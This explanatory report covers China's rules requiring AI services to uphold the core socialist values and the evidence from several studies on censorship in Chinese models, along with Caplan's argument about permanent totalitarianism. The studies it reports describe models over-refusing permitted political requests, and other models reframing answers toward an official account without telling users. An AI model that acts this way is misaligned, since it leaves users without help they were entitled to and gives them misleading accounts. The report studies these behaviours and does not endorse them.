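# AI and the entrenchment of authoritarian values: China's core socialist values rules and the risk of permanent totalitarian rule

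## What do China's rules require of AI services?

Since 15 August 2023, China has required companies that offer AI text, image, audio or video generators to the mainland public to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve terms that the Chinese Communist Party promotes and officially defines. The requirement is the clearest case so far of a state choosing the values of AI systems, and it bears on the larger worry that AI could help a dictatorship last indefinitely. The economist Bryan Caplan asked in 2008 what could make a totalitarian regime permanent, and later writers have argued that AI could.

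In an authoritarian regime, rulers restrict opposition and voters cannot remove them through free elections. A totalitarian regime also tries to control all of society, including people's beliefs, through an official ideology and either terror or close supervision. Stalin's Soviet Union is the usual example. "Lock-in" means that some feature of the world, such as a set of values or a ruling group, is very likely to persist for a very long time. A government could put its values into AI without those values lasting, and the values could last without keeping the government in power, so each of these three outcomes needs its own evidence.

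The AI systems in question are mostly language models, and China's rules apply at each of the three stages that shape what users see. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, so what the text contains or lacks shapes what the model can learn. In further training, often called fine-tuning, people write or grade sample answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the approved ones. Finally, separate software can check each question and answer and block some of them.

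### The twelve values and Article 4

The party announced the values at its 18th National Congress in 2012, in three groups of four:

- for the nation: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony
- for society: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law
- for the individual: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship

A liberal reader could endorse most of the values on that list but would define them differently from the party. In official usage, "democracy" means consultation and representation under the party's leadership, not elections that the party could lose.

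The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the core socialist values. The same clause bans content that incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The rest of the article covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy.

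These duties apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A laboratory can study an uncensored model, a bank can run one for its own staff, and a Chinese company can sell one abroad without coming under the Measures, though other laws may still apply. Article 20 lets the CAC call on other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that reach mainland users, which in practice means blocking them.

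The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, was much stricter than the final text issued in July. It required generated content to be true and accurate, and it made providers guarantee the truth and objectivity of their training data, which no developer of a language model could do. The July text requires only "effective measures" to improve these qualities. The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content; the final text keeps the retraining but drops the deadline. Security assessments, which the draft required before every public launch, are now required only for services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. The government also added an explicit exemption for research and internal use, and removed a real-name requirement for users and a specific scale of fines. These changes relaxed much that would have slowed the industry, but the requirement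 on values stayed, with only "embody" changed to "uphold".

### From training data to filing

Engineers cannot test whether a model "upholds" a value such as patriotism. In February 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published criteria they can test. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks in five groups, the first of which is content that violates the core socialist values. The eight entries in that group closely follow the prohibitions in Article 4 and end with a catch-all for anything else that laws and regulations prohibit. None of the twelve values is listed, so for compliance purposes a model upholds them if it avoids these eight kinds of content.

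A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since taken this document's place. SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation issued with the national standards agency, took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped to draft it. It keeps the main numbers:

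| What the provider checks | Size or sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample of the source | Reject if over 5% is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 keywords | Update at least weekly |
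| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it must refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it must not refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 2025 standard moves most of the numbers into an appendix "for reference", though the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass rate stay in the main text. The GB/T label means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but a provider that wants approval has little reason to treat it as optional, since one of the standard's stated purposes is to support the approval process. Still, CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated SAMR's text, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are in such a fiercely competitive industry.

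Suppose a user in Shanghai asks a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the protest movement in Beijing and killed many civilians. Neither document names the event, so the provider has to place it under a general heading, most obviously harm to the national image.

The rules affect a model's answers by restricting the text it is trained on. When the developer gathers text, staff sample each source and exclude any website with more than 5% offending content, including its harmless pages. A Chinese-language news site run by exiles would probably fail. TC260 also barred any information that the authorities had blocked under the cybersecurity laws, which would exclude many foreign accounts of the events of 1989, but the 2025 standard does not repeat that clause. Providers may use foreign text if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic text. Developers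 then screen the remaining text with keyword lists, human spot checks and classifiers (software that sorts text into categories). A model will probably still learn something about the events of 1989, because the checks tolerate a few per cent of failures and a large model can learn a good deal from passing references.

During fine-tuning, annotators produce example answers or labels for the risks, and a second person must approve every item that concerns safety. At this stage, the model can learn to decline a question, change the subject, or give the official account.

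Once the service is running, software compares the user's words with the keyword library, which must have at least 200 entries for each of the eight values risks and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. A match can block the question before it reaches the model. Under the 2024 document, a user who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row, or five times in a day, faced measures such as suspension. Under the current standard, the provider sets the limit.

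Both documents require the model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. The bank of questions that a model must not refuse has to cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. A model that refused every question about China would therefore fail, since it may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 questions in the sample. The safest course for a provider is to offer a model that declines to discuss 4 June but talks fluently about the party's record in the 1980s, without harming the national image. The rules go beyond older forms of internet censorship, where deletion was enough, because they also restrict what a chatbot can say when it has to answer.

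If a service produces a forbidden answer, Article 14 requires the provider to stop and remove it, correct the model through further training, and report it to the authorities.

Before launch, the provider tests the service itself or hires an outside assessor, then marks each provision as conforming, not conforming or not applicable. The 2024 document required at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, to sign an in-house report, which gives them a personal reason to be cautious. Article 17 of the Interim Measures then requires a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces this criterion to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. In practice, the CAC's provincial office examines the application first and the national office decides.

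### What 2025 and 2026 added

SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), a companion standard on training data, took effect on the same day as the main standard. It repeats the 5% limit and requires several sources for each type of data. Any training batch that includes foreign data must also include a reasonable share of domestic data. Data for alignment, the training that adjusts a model's conduct, must fit "human values or ethics". The core socialist values come in only by cross-reference, because "illegal and unhealthy" is defined as the first 29 risks in the main standard, but that is enough to bring in the political requirements. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), in a note on an earlier draft, interprets "safety" as covering physical safety and disinformation as well as the censorship of criticism of party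 rule.

Official bodies have begun to supply text as well as restrict it. *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，数据量120GB* (钛媒体, 2026) reports that the Cyber Security Association of China released version 4.0 of its Chinese Internet Basic Corpus on 15 September 2026. The announcement presents the corpus as a foundation for industry and does not describe any political vetting. *主流价值语料生态联盟召开工作会* (人民网, 2026) reports that three months earlier, an alliance explicitly devoted to "mainstream values" training text held a working meeting. Large models train on many terabytes of text, so the new 120-gigabyte corpus can supplement their training data but cannot replace it.

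The biggest legal addition concerns AI companions. Measures in force since 15 July 2026 cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and question-answering tools are not covered. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the measures article by article. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and they need a guardian's consent before offering other companion services to children under 14. If users show signs of dependence, providers must remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Providers must also contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life seems to be in danger. A service needs a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000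 monthly users, and app stores must check that the assessment has been done.

The rules include political clauses alongside these protections. Article 8 bans content that violates the core socialist values or promotes "historical nihilism", the party's term for rejecting its account of history, and Article 11 requires training data to comply with the values. When the draft appeared, Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* said it would be a major challenge to turn the data requirement into concrete compliance steps. Companies will most likely reuse the eight forbidden categories and the keyword lists they already have.

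*China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that a national campaign had removed 5.61 million items by early September 2026 and acted against 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. The stated targets are false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. The operators of Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and other chatbots tightened their review of training data and output. The cases that the CAC published involve face-swapping, voice-cloning and sexually explicit AI characters, and none involves dissent. But the CAC chose which cases to publish, so they are weak evidence about the millions of other items removed.

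### Political control, child protection and fraud

The rules cover more than censorship. Of the 31 risks, 23 fall outside the values group, including discrimination, theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and useless medical advice. Even the values group includes terrorism and ethnic hatred, which many democracies also restrict. CSET's preface to its translation of the TC260 document sensibly distinguishes risks that regulators recognise internationally, such as biased algorithms and copyright infringement, from guidelines on questions about China's political system and history, which reflect the country's tightly censored internet.

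The two aims are harder to separate in practice. The same keyword library and filing serve both, and "false and harmful information" can cover a faked earthquake photograph or an accurate report that officials call a rumour. Official publicity tends to lead with whichever aim suits the audience. *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (2026), a report on the Hunan provincial government's website, mentions protecting children in its headline. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) lists national security and the public interest among the aims of the same measures.

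Chinese leaders state the political motive openly. In November 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that a party unable to pass the test of the internet would also fail "the test of remaining in power over the long term". Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, repeated the line a year later in an article for the party journal *Qiushi*, which is translated in *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (Cowhig, 2026). The Chinese original, *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (庄, 2026), includes large models and AI agents among the things regulators now have to govern. An editorial in the same issue, *持续营造风清气正的网络生态* (求是, 2026), ties online governance to the security of the regime and cites unrest in the Middle East and North Africa as a warning. It also discusses fraud, leaks of personal data, pensioners talked into buying shoddy goods and children hooked on vulgar videos.

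Scholars offer a wider range of reasons for the rules. The legal scholar Zou Xuegeng defends them as a way to have both development and security, and points to criminals who clone faces and voices (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*). Comparing the two countries' approaches to AI companions, 辛 (2026) argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* that American law treats AI as a neutral tool and leaves adults to bear the results of their choices, while China accepts that users are vulnerable and builds values into the design. 杨 (2025) argues in *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对* that this neutrality disguises the ideology that training data and model design carry, whether or not anyone admits it. *人工智能时代主流意识形态传播中的风险及其化解路径*, an article on the risks that AI poses to official ideology, reaches the party's conclusion that the response should be founded on party leadership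 and guided by the core socialist values.

No AI model is neutral, because every developer selects text and rewards some answers over others. It does not follow that one party should choose the values for a whole country and keep rival choices off the market. The rules on fraud and on children would work just as well without the values clause, and only the argument from regime security requires it.

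### Fixed values, or whatever the party currently means by them?

Some prohibitions have not changed. The 2023 Measures, both versions of the safety requirements and the 2026 rules on AI companions all list subversion of state power, the overthrow of the socialist system and separatism among their prohibitions. Providers can safely expect the next document to include them too.

Most of the rest depends on decisions that officials make elsewhere. The Interim Measures do not define the twelve values. The catch-all category in the SAMR standard covers any content that laws and regulations prohibit, so it grows whenever they prohibit more. Providers update the keyword library at least once a week and the test questions at least once a month, and they employ monitoring staff whose duties include keeping up with national policy. Even a model that runs on a user's phone must receive new keywords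 when the phone goes online.

These updates matter because the party's line can change quickly. Through most of 2022, officials presented the "zero-COVID" lockdowns as proof of the political system's superiority, and in December the government abandoned them. A model trained on the earlier text and not updated would have kept defending a policy the party had dropped. Under the present rules, the provider would have to update its keyword filter within about a week and its tests within about a month. What the model absorbed in training would take longer to change.

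The rules therefore tie models to whoever interprets the values more than to a fixed doctrine. If the party redefined "democracy", the same lists and filings would apply the new meaning to every registered chatbot, and a successor government that took over the CAC could use them to impose its own values. The system also depends on constant updates, because a model that nobody updates keeps the values it had when its training stopped, even if Beijing's views have since changed.

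## Do Chinese models carry the state's values, and do those values spread?

Chinese models carry the state's values, at least on the subjects that matter most to the party. They refuse more questions about Chinese politics than foreign models do, and their answers more often follow the official account. It is harder to show that the 2023 rules cause this, because Chinese developers also use different training text and serve different customers.

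*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, February 2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had suppressed on social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

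When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models were three of OpenAI's GPT models and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused nothing, and none of the five refused more than 2.8% of the questions. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

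The evidence on errors is weaker. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American models, which ranged from 6% to 10%. Some of the errors were plainly political. One answer disputed that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist, and another described internet censorship as lawful management without mentioning the national firewall. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese expert on nuclear weapons. That error could have occurred because the model's training data contained almost nothing about Liu, though censorship may be why it contained so little.

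### Are the rules responsible?

Training data is the most obvious rival explanation. Censors have been deleting Chinese text for decades, so a model might avoid a subject because its Chinese sources do. If so, the same model should refuse much less often in English. Pan and Xu found that models refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Training data may still contribute, because a Chinese developer selects the English text too.

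Chinese models might also be technically weaker, or their customers might want different things. To test this, Pan and Xu chose 30 less sensitive questions, about topics such as regulations and historical events that people in China can discuss publicly. A weak model should do badly on these too, and so should one built for customers with no interest in politics. But the gap between Chinese and American models shrank sharply. This is the paper's most persuasive result, although it doesn't show whether companies were following a legal order or guessing what would get them into trouble. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model released before the Interim Measures took effect. That fits the regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM has academic origins, and one model is not enough evidence to settle the matter. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish cause.

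Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023 and the fourth from early 2025. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer ones, including Doubao, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, with a more precise design. The researchers wrote 72 requests from an imaginary citizen who wanted help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and made three versions of each, changing only the names of the cities and the word for the government. In English, the Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the city was Chinese it steered the user towards official channels. Because the task was the same, neither general caution nor lack of ability can explain the difference. The gap in refusal rates was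 about 42 points smaller when the requests were in Chinese, but it did not disappear.

The refusals also match the party's known priorities. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but delete posts that could bring people together to act. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising people, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise even when the aim was to support the government.

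But the models were less selective than the censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. When the researchers asked them to classify such requests instead of answering them, three of the four models correctly classified 95% as not organising anyone. The companies probably let their models refuse too much because a forbidden answer would do the companies more harm than an unhelpful one.

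Liu and colleagues also compared requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging an election, with equally harmful non-political requests, but found no statistically reliable difference between the Chinese and American models. The Chinese models differ in how they treat China, and they may be no more cautious than others about politics in general.

### From refusal to reframing

A model can also answer a question with the government's version of events, which researchers call reframing. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) found early signs of this in DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked it to comment on 646 topics from articles that the Chinese authorities had censored. Only 12 topics produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (about 11%), the answer contained none of the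 topic's key words, although the reasoning contained some. None of the 20 neutral topics produced either result. The 72 probably include some polite refusals, which would help explain why Pan and Xu recorded a far higher refusal rate for DeepSeek.

Qiu and colleagues then had a second DeepSeek model write an answer from the same reasoning, and compared it with the original. The original answers about particular events often left out words such as "transparency" and "fact". Those on broader subjects used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than the second model's answers did. The researchers link these two words to the style of the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, but the link is weak because company brochures also use them often.

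*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) measured reframing directly, in 21,708 trials on nine downloadable models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. In most trials the model had to describe a picture, and in some it had to introduce a person or event by name. Two AI judges looked for answers that advanced the official account, such as one that called a column of tanks in Beijing a "military parade". Three human experts checked a sample of 200.

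The Chinese models reframed 12.9% of their answers and the two foreign models 4.0%. For politically sensitive pictures the rates were 18.4% and 5.9%, and for harmless ones 3.5% and 0.4%. Language mattered about as much as origin: across all nine models, questions in Chinese produced reframing 16.0% of the time and questions in English 5.9%. The most striking result concerns four generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

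| Model | Release | Refusals | Reframed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Four models are too few for a statistically significant trend, and they differ in size and design. Newer models may also recognise more of the pictures, and a model cannot reframe a picture it does not recognise. The human experts often disagreed about what counted as reframing. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was 3.2 times based on the first AI judge's ratings, but 1.6 times based on the second's. All nine models are small enough to run on a home computer, so the figures may not hold for the companies' main products.

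*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, tests four larger models on the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. On the ten most sensitive topics, material about China displaced much of the answer in 24% of English answers and 59% of Mandarin ones, even though most of the questions had nothing to do with China. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

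The models differed greatly. GLM-5's rate rose from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5's was about 14% in both. A much smaller version of Qwen 3.5 had the highest rate of reframing in the tests by Yang and colleagues, so brand alone doesn't reliably predict how a model will answer. CEIAS asked each question only once per language, used an AI to score the answers, and reached the models through an intermediary whose suppliers may add their own instructions.

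It is too early to say that censorship in general is moving from refusal to reframing. The evidence of change over time comes from one family of small models, and the newer models that Liu and colleagues tested still refused most requests about China in English. The form of censorship seems to depend on the request. Models mostly refuse to help people organise, and they reframe when people ask for facts. They also deflect more in Chinese. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 23% of political answers in Chinese avoided the task without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. The rules give companies a reason to move away from refusal, since a model that refuses too many permitted questions about China fails its test.

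A shift from refusal to reframing would matter because users are less likely to notice reframing. Users who get a refusal know that something is missing and can look elsewhere. A reframed answer is fluent and on topic, so only someone who already knows the subject will see what is wrong. Researchers can miss it too. Yang and colleagues found that a keyword search caught 73% of refusals but fewer than 5% of reframed answers. Reframing also leaves less of a public trace than older censorship, because other people may have seen a post before censors deleted it, while a chatbot's answer usually has one reader.

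### How state media reach foreign models

State values can also enter models that Chinese regulators don't oversee, because developers everywhere collect training text from the open web, and much of the Chinese-language web repeats what the state has published. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) traced this route in six studies.

The researchers collected about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from a party study app. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. About 3.1 million pages matched. That is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned plenary meetings of the party's Central Committee, 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching pages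 came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the material.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the companies' models had memorised by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. Five commercial models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Their training data therefore almost certainly included such state-media text.

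To test whether scripted articles change a model's answers, the team further trained Llama 2, whose training data included little Chinese, on Chinese documents. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a weaker effect in the same direction. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the model's description of China from an autocracy to a democratic country.

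The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers warn that the documents a model has seen most recently tend to influence it more. The experiment shows that the route exists, but not how much it matters in ChatGPT.

Two further studies looked for the effect in commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, and about half the time when the question was not about China. When an AI judged the answers, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Real users' questions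 gave similar results.

The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models favoured its government when the question was in the local language instead of English.

In the Llama experiment, scripted articles moved the model further than ordinary Chinese text did. This is the best evidence against the alternative explanation that people who write in Chinese simply think better of their government than people who write in English. The commercial models in the paper have since been retired, but the team found the same pattern when it repeated the tests on GPT-5.5 and other recent models.

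Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments meant to influence foreign models in this way. But China now openly wants to supply the data they train on. *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows* (Pierson and Wang, August 2026) reports on a government plan to share Chinese datasets worldwide. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory already gives away WanJuan, a large collection designed to fit "mainstream Chinese values", in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. Such data could have the most influence in languages with little other good text online.

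### What happens when others build on Chinese models?

Anyone can download many Chinese models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and build a product on them. The model families that Yang and colleagues tested have hundreds of millions of downloads in total, mostly for the Chinese families, although a download is not the same as a user. Pan and Xu mention GeoGPT, a Qwen-based chatbot for geologists that has already raised worries about censorship.

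Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets whatever the model learned in training, but not the keyword filters the company runs on its own service. Yang and colleagues tested downloadable models, so the reframing they found must come largely from training. A developer that trains one model for both China and foreign markets will therefore export the domestic limits too.

Censorship can also pass from one model to another. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites earlier work in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it, meaning trained to imitate its answers. Ko's own test asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status and passed only answers that acknowledged the island's sovereignty. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese and only one in English, the reverse of the usual pattern. Ko suspects propaganda aimed at English speakers,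 but ten questions are too few to show that, and Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament.

Developers who have the weights can remove much of the censorship with further training, but training for another purpose may leave it in place. In the Llama experiment, Waight and colleagues gave the model standard English-language training after training it on the Chinese articles, and the slant remained. A company that adapts Qwen to process invoices has little reason to check its answers about Xinjiang, and will probably pass on any censorship or slant they contain.

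### Is this different from a company choosing values?

American companies choose values for their models too, and some of the results look similar. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models, most of them American, as Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. The American models in the study by Liu and colleagues refused 22.9% of requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy.

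Owners can also interfere directly. Waight and colleagues note that xAI admitted a change to its Grok chatbot had steered it towards a particular political topic. In both countries, unelected people make these choices, and users cannot see most of them.

Unlike one company's refusals, a law that binds every public service leaves users no alternative. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Oversight Board's political requests, so someone Claude refused could use one of them instead. Chinese models vary only in how strictly they apply the same prohibitions, and no approved service may argue for ending one-party rule.

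The Chinese rules also protect the government that wrote them. American models will help people criticise the American president, while Chinese models are most restrictive about China's own leaders. Publicity can also make a company correct its model, as when Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. A Chinese user who tried to publicise a chatbot's political bias would have to get past the same censors. These differences would shrink if one or two companies came to dominate the market, or if a democratic government began to dictate what models may say.

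### Do users believe what the models tell them?

None of these studies measured what users believe. Waight and colleagues point to a growing number of experiments in which language models changed people's opinions, but those experiments did not test years of exposure to a censored chatbot. Many people in China have already heard the official account at school and on television, so hearing it again may change little. They may also repeat it without believing it. An answer as clumsy as Kimi's on Australia could even make readers suspicious.

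The effect is likely to be larger on people who know little about the subject and do not realise whose account they are reading. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers on the Waight study, told Pierson and Wang that people would react very differently if they knew an answer came from the *People's Daily*. To measure the effect, researchers would have to follow users of different chatbots for months and compare how their views change.

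## What could make a totalitarian regime permanent?

The best-known totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years before the Allies defeated them. Soviet leaders killed and imprisoned far fewer people after Stalin's death in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping began to dismantle Mao's system within a few years of Mao's death in 1976. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world was lucky. If the world was lucky, a later regime could learn from these failures and achieve "stable totalitarianism", totalitarian rule that lasts for centuries or longer.

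Caplan thinks it was mostly luck that the totalitarian regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao did not last. Once Hitler was dictator, he faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did, so a more cautious Hitler could probably have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, through famines that killed millions. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan infers that the Soviet and Chinese systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them, even though they still could have. He concedes that the evidence is thin, since the governments of the Soviet bloc fell together and count as roughly one case.

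### Why successors soften

On this account, whether a totalitarian regime lasts depends on how committed its next leader is. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, released most of the slave labourers and told the party that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised its loyal members. The men who removed Khrushchev stopped public discussion of the party's crimes, but they grew old, and in 1985 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan thinks the party could have prevented this by considering only hard-liners, and that Mao could likewise have prevented reform in China by killing Deng and everyone else he suspected of favouring capitalism.

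Caplan mainly attributes the loss of commitment to comparison with freer countries. People in those countries were plainly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime can protect its officials' beliefs by cutting the country off from the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But totalitarian societies are bad at inventing things, so a country that also stops borrowing foreign ideas falls further behind, until its neighbours can overthrow the government at little risk to themselves.

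The dilemma disappears if no free countries are left. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no direct evidence that people could live better. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would have nearly the same advantage. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger. He expects it to come gradually, through unions like the EU and agreements on problems such as climate change, and he fears that exaggerated warnings of catastrophe will speed it up.

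Caplan thinks the main technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. A party could use brain scans or genetic tests to keep doubters out of its ranks, or drugs to make people docile. A leader whose doctors could stop him ageing would need no successor. Caplan does not include better surveillance, because the Soviet party after Stalin kept the country in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat came from hidden sceptics inside the party, whom cameras would not expose.

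Avoiding world government has a drawback, because countries may need to act together against engineered pandemics or climate change. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, judges in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might even protect people from totalitarianism better than separate states do. Caplan replied that any world government would start out democratic, but that if it decayed there would be no free country left outside it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* raises the related problem that people harmed by a world government could not move away from it.

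### What does Caplan's 5% mean?

Caplan gives a probability of 5% that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for 1,000 years or more. He also gives figures for particular futures:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
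| The number of countries does not fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two figures differ by a factor of 250, so nearly all the risk Caplan sees depends on political unification. But the figures don't fit well with his statement that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge". If "likely" means at least 50%, a 25% risk under a single government implies an overall risk of at least 12.5%. Perhaps he had in mind a looser union in which separate countries survive.

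Caplan offers the numbers to make disagreements precise, and they are useful for little else, because there is no record of past world governments from which to estimate a rate. His 5% is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly over the first 1,000 years. In a post on the blog Econlib (2008), he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, but it describes his estimate as one of perpetual totalitarianism, when his definition includes even a regime that falls after 1,500 years. The estimate is also much older than today's language models and does not isolate the effect of AI.

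### Did the leaders lose faith, or lose control?

Caplan's explanation relies on both belief in an ideology and willingness to kill for power, though a person can have one without the other. In a blog post, Caplan (2010) stressed the willingness to kill. The economist Arnold Kling had blamed the Soviet collapse on corruption, and Caplan answered that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

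Willingness to use force seems to explain much of the difference between the Soviet Union and China. By 1989 Deng had abandoned most of Mao's economics, yet he sent the army against the protesters in Beijing. Leaders willing to use force also need officers who will carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners detained Gorbachev in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow, but troops would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup failed within three days.

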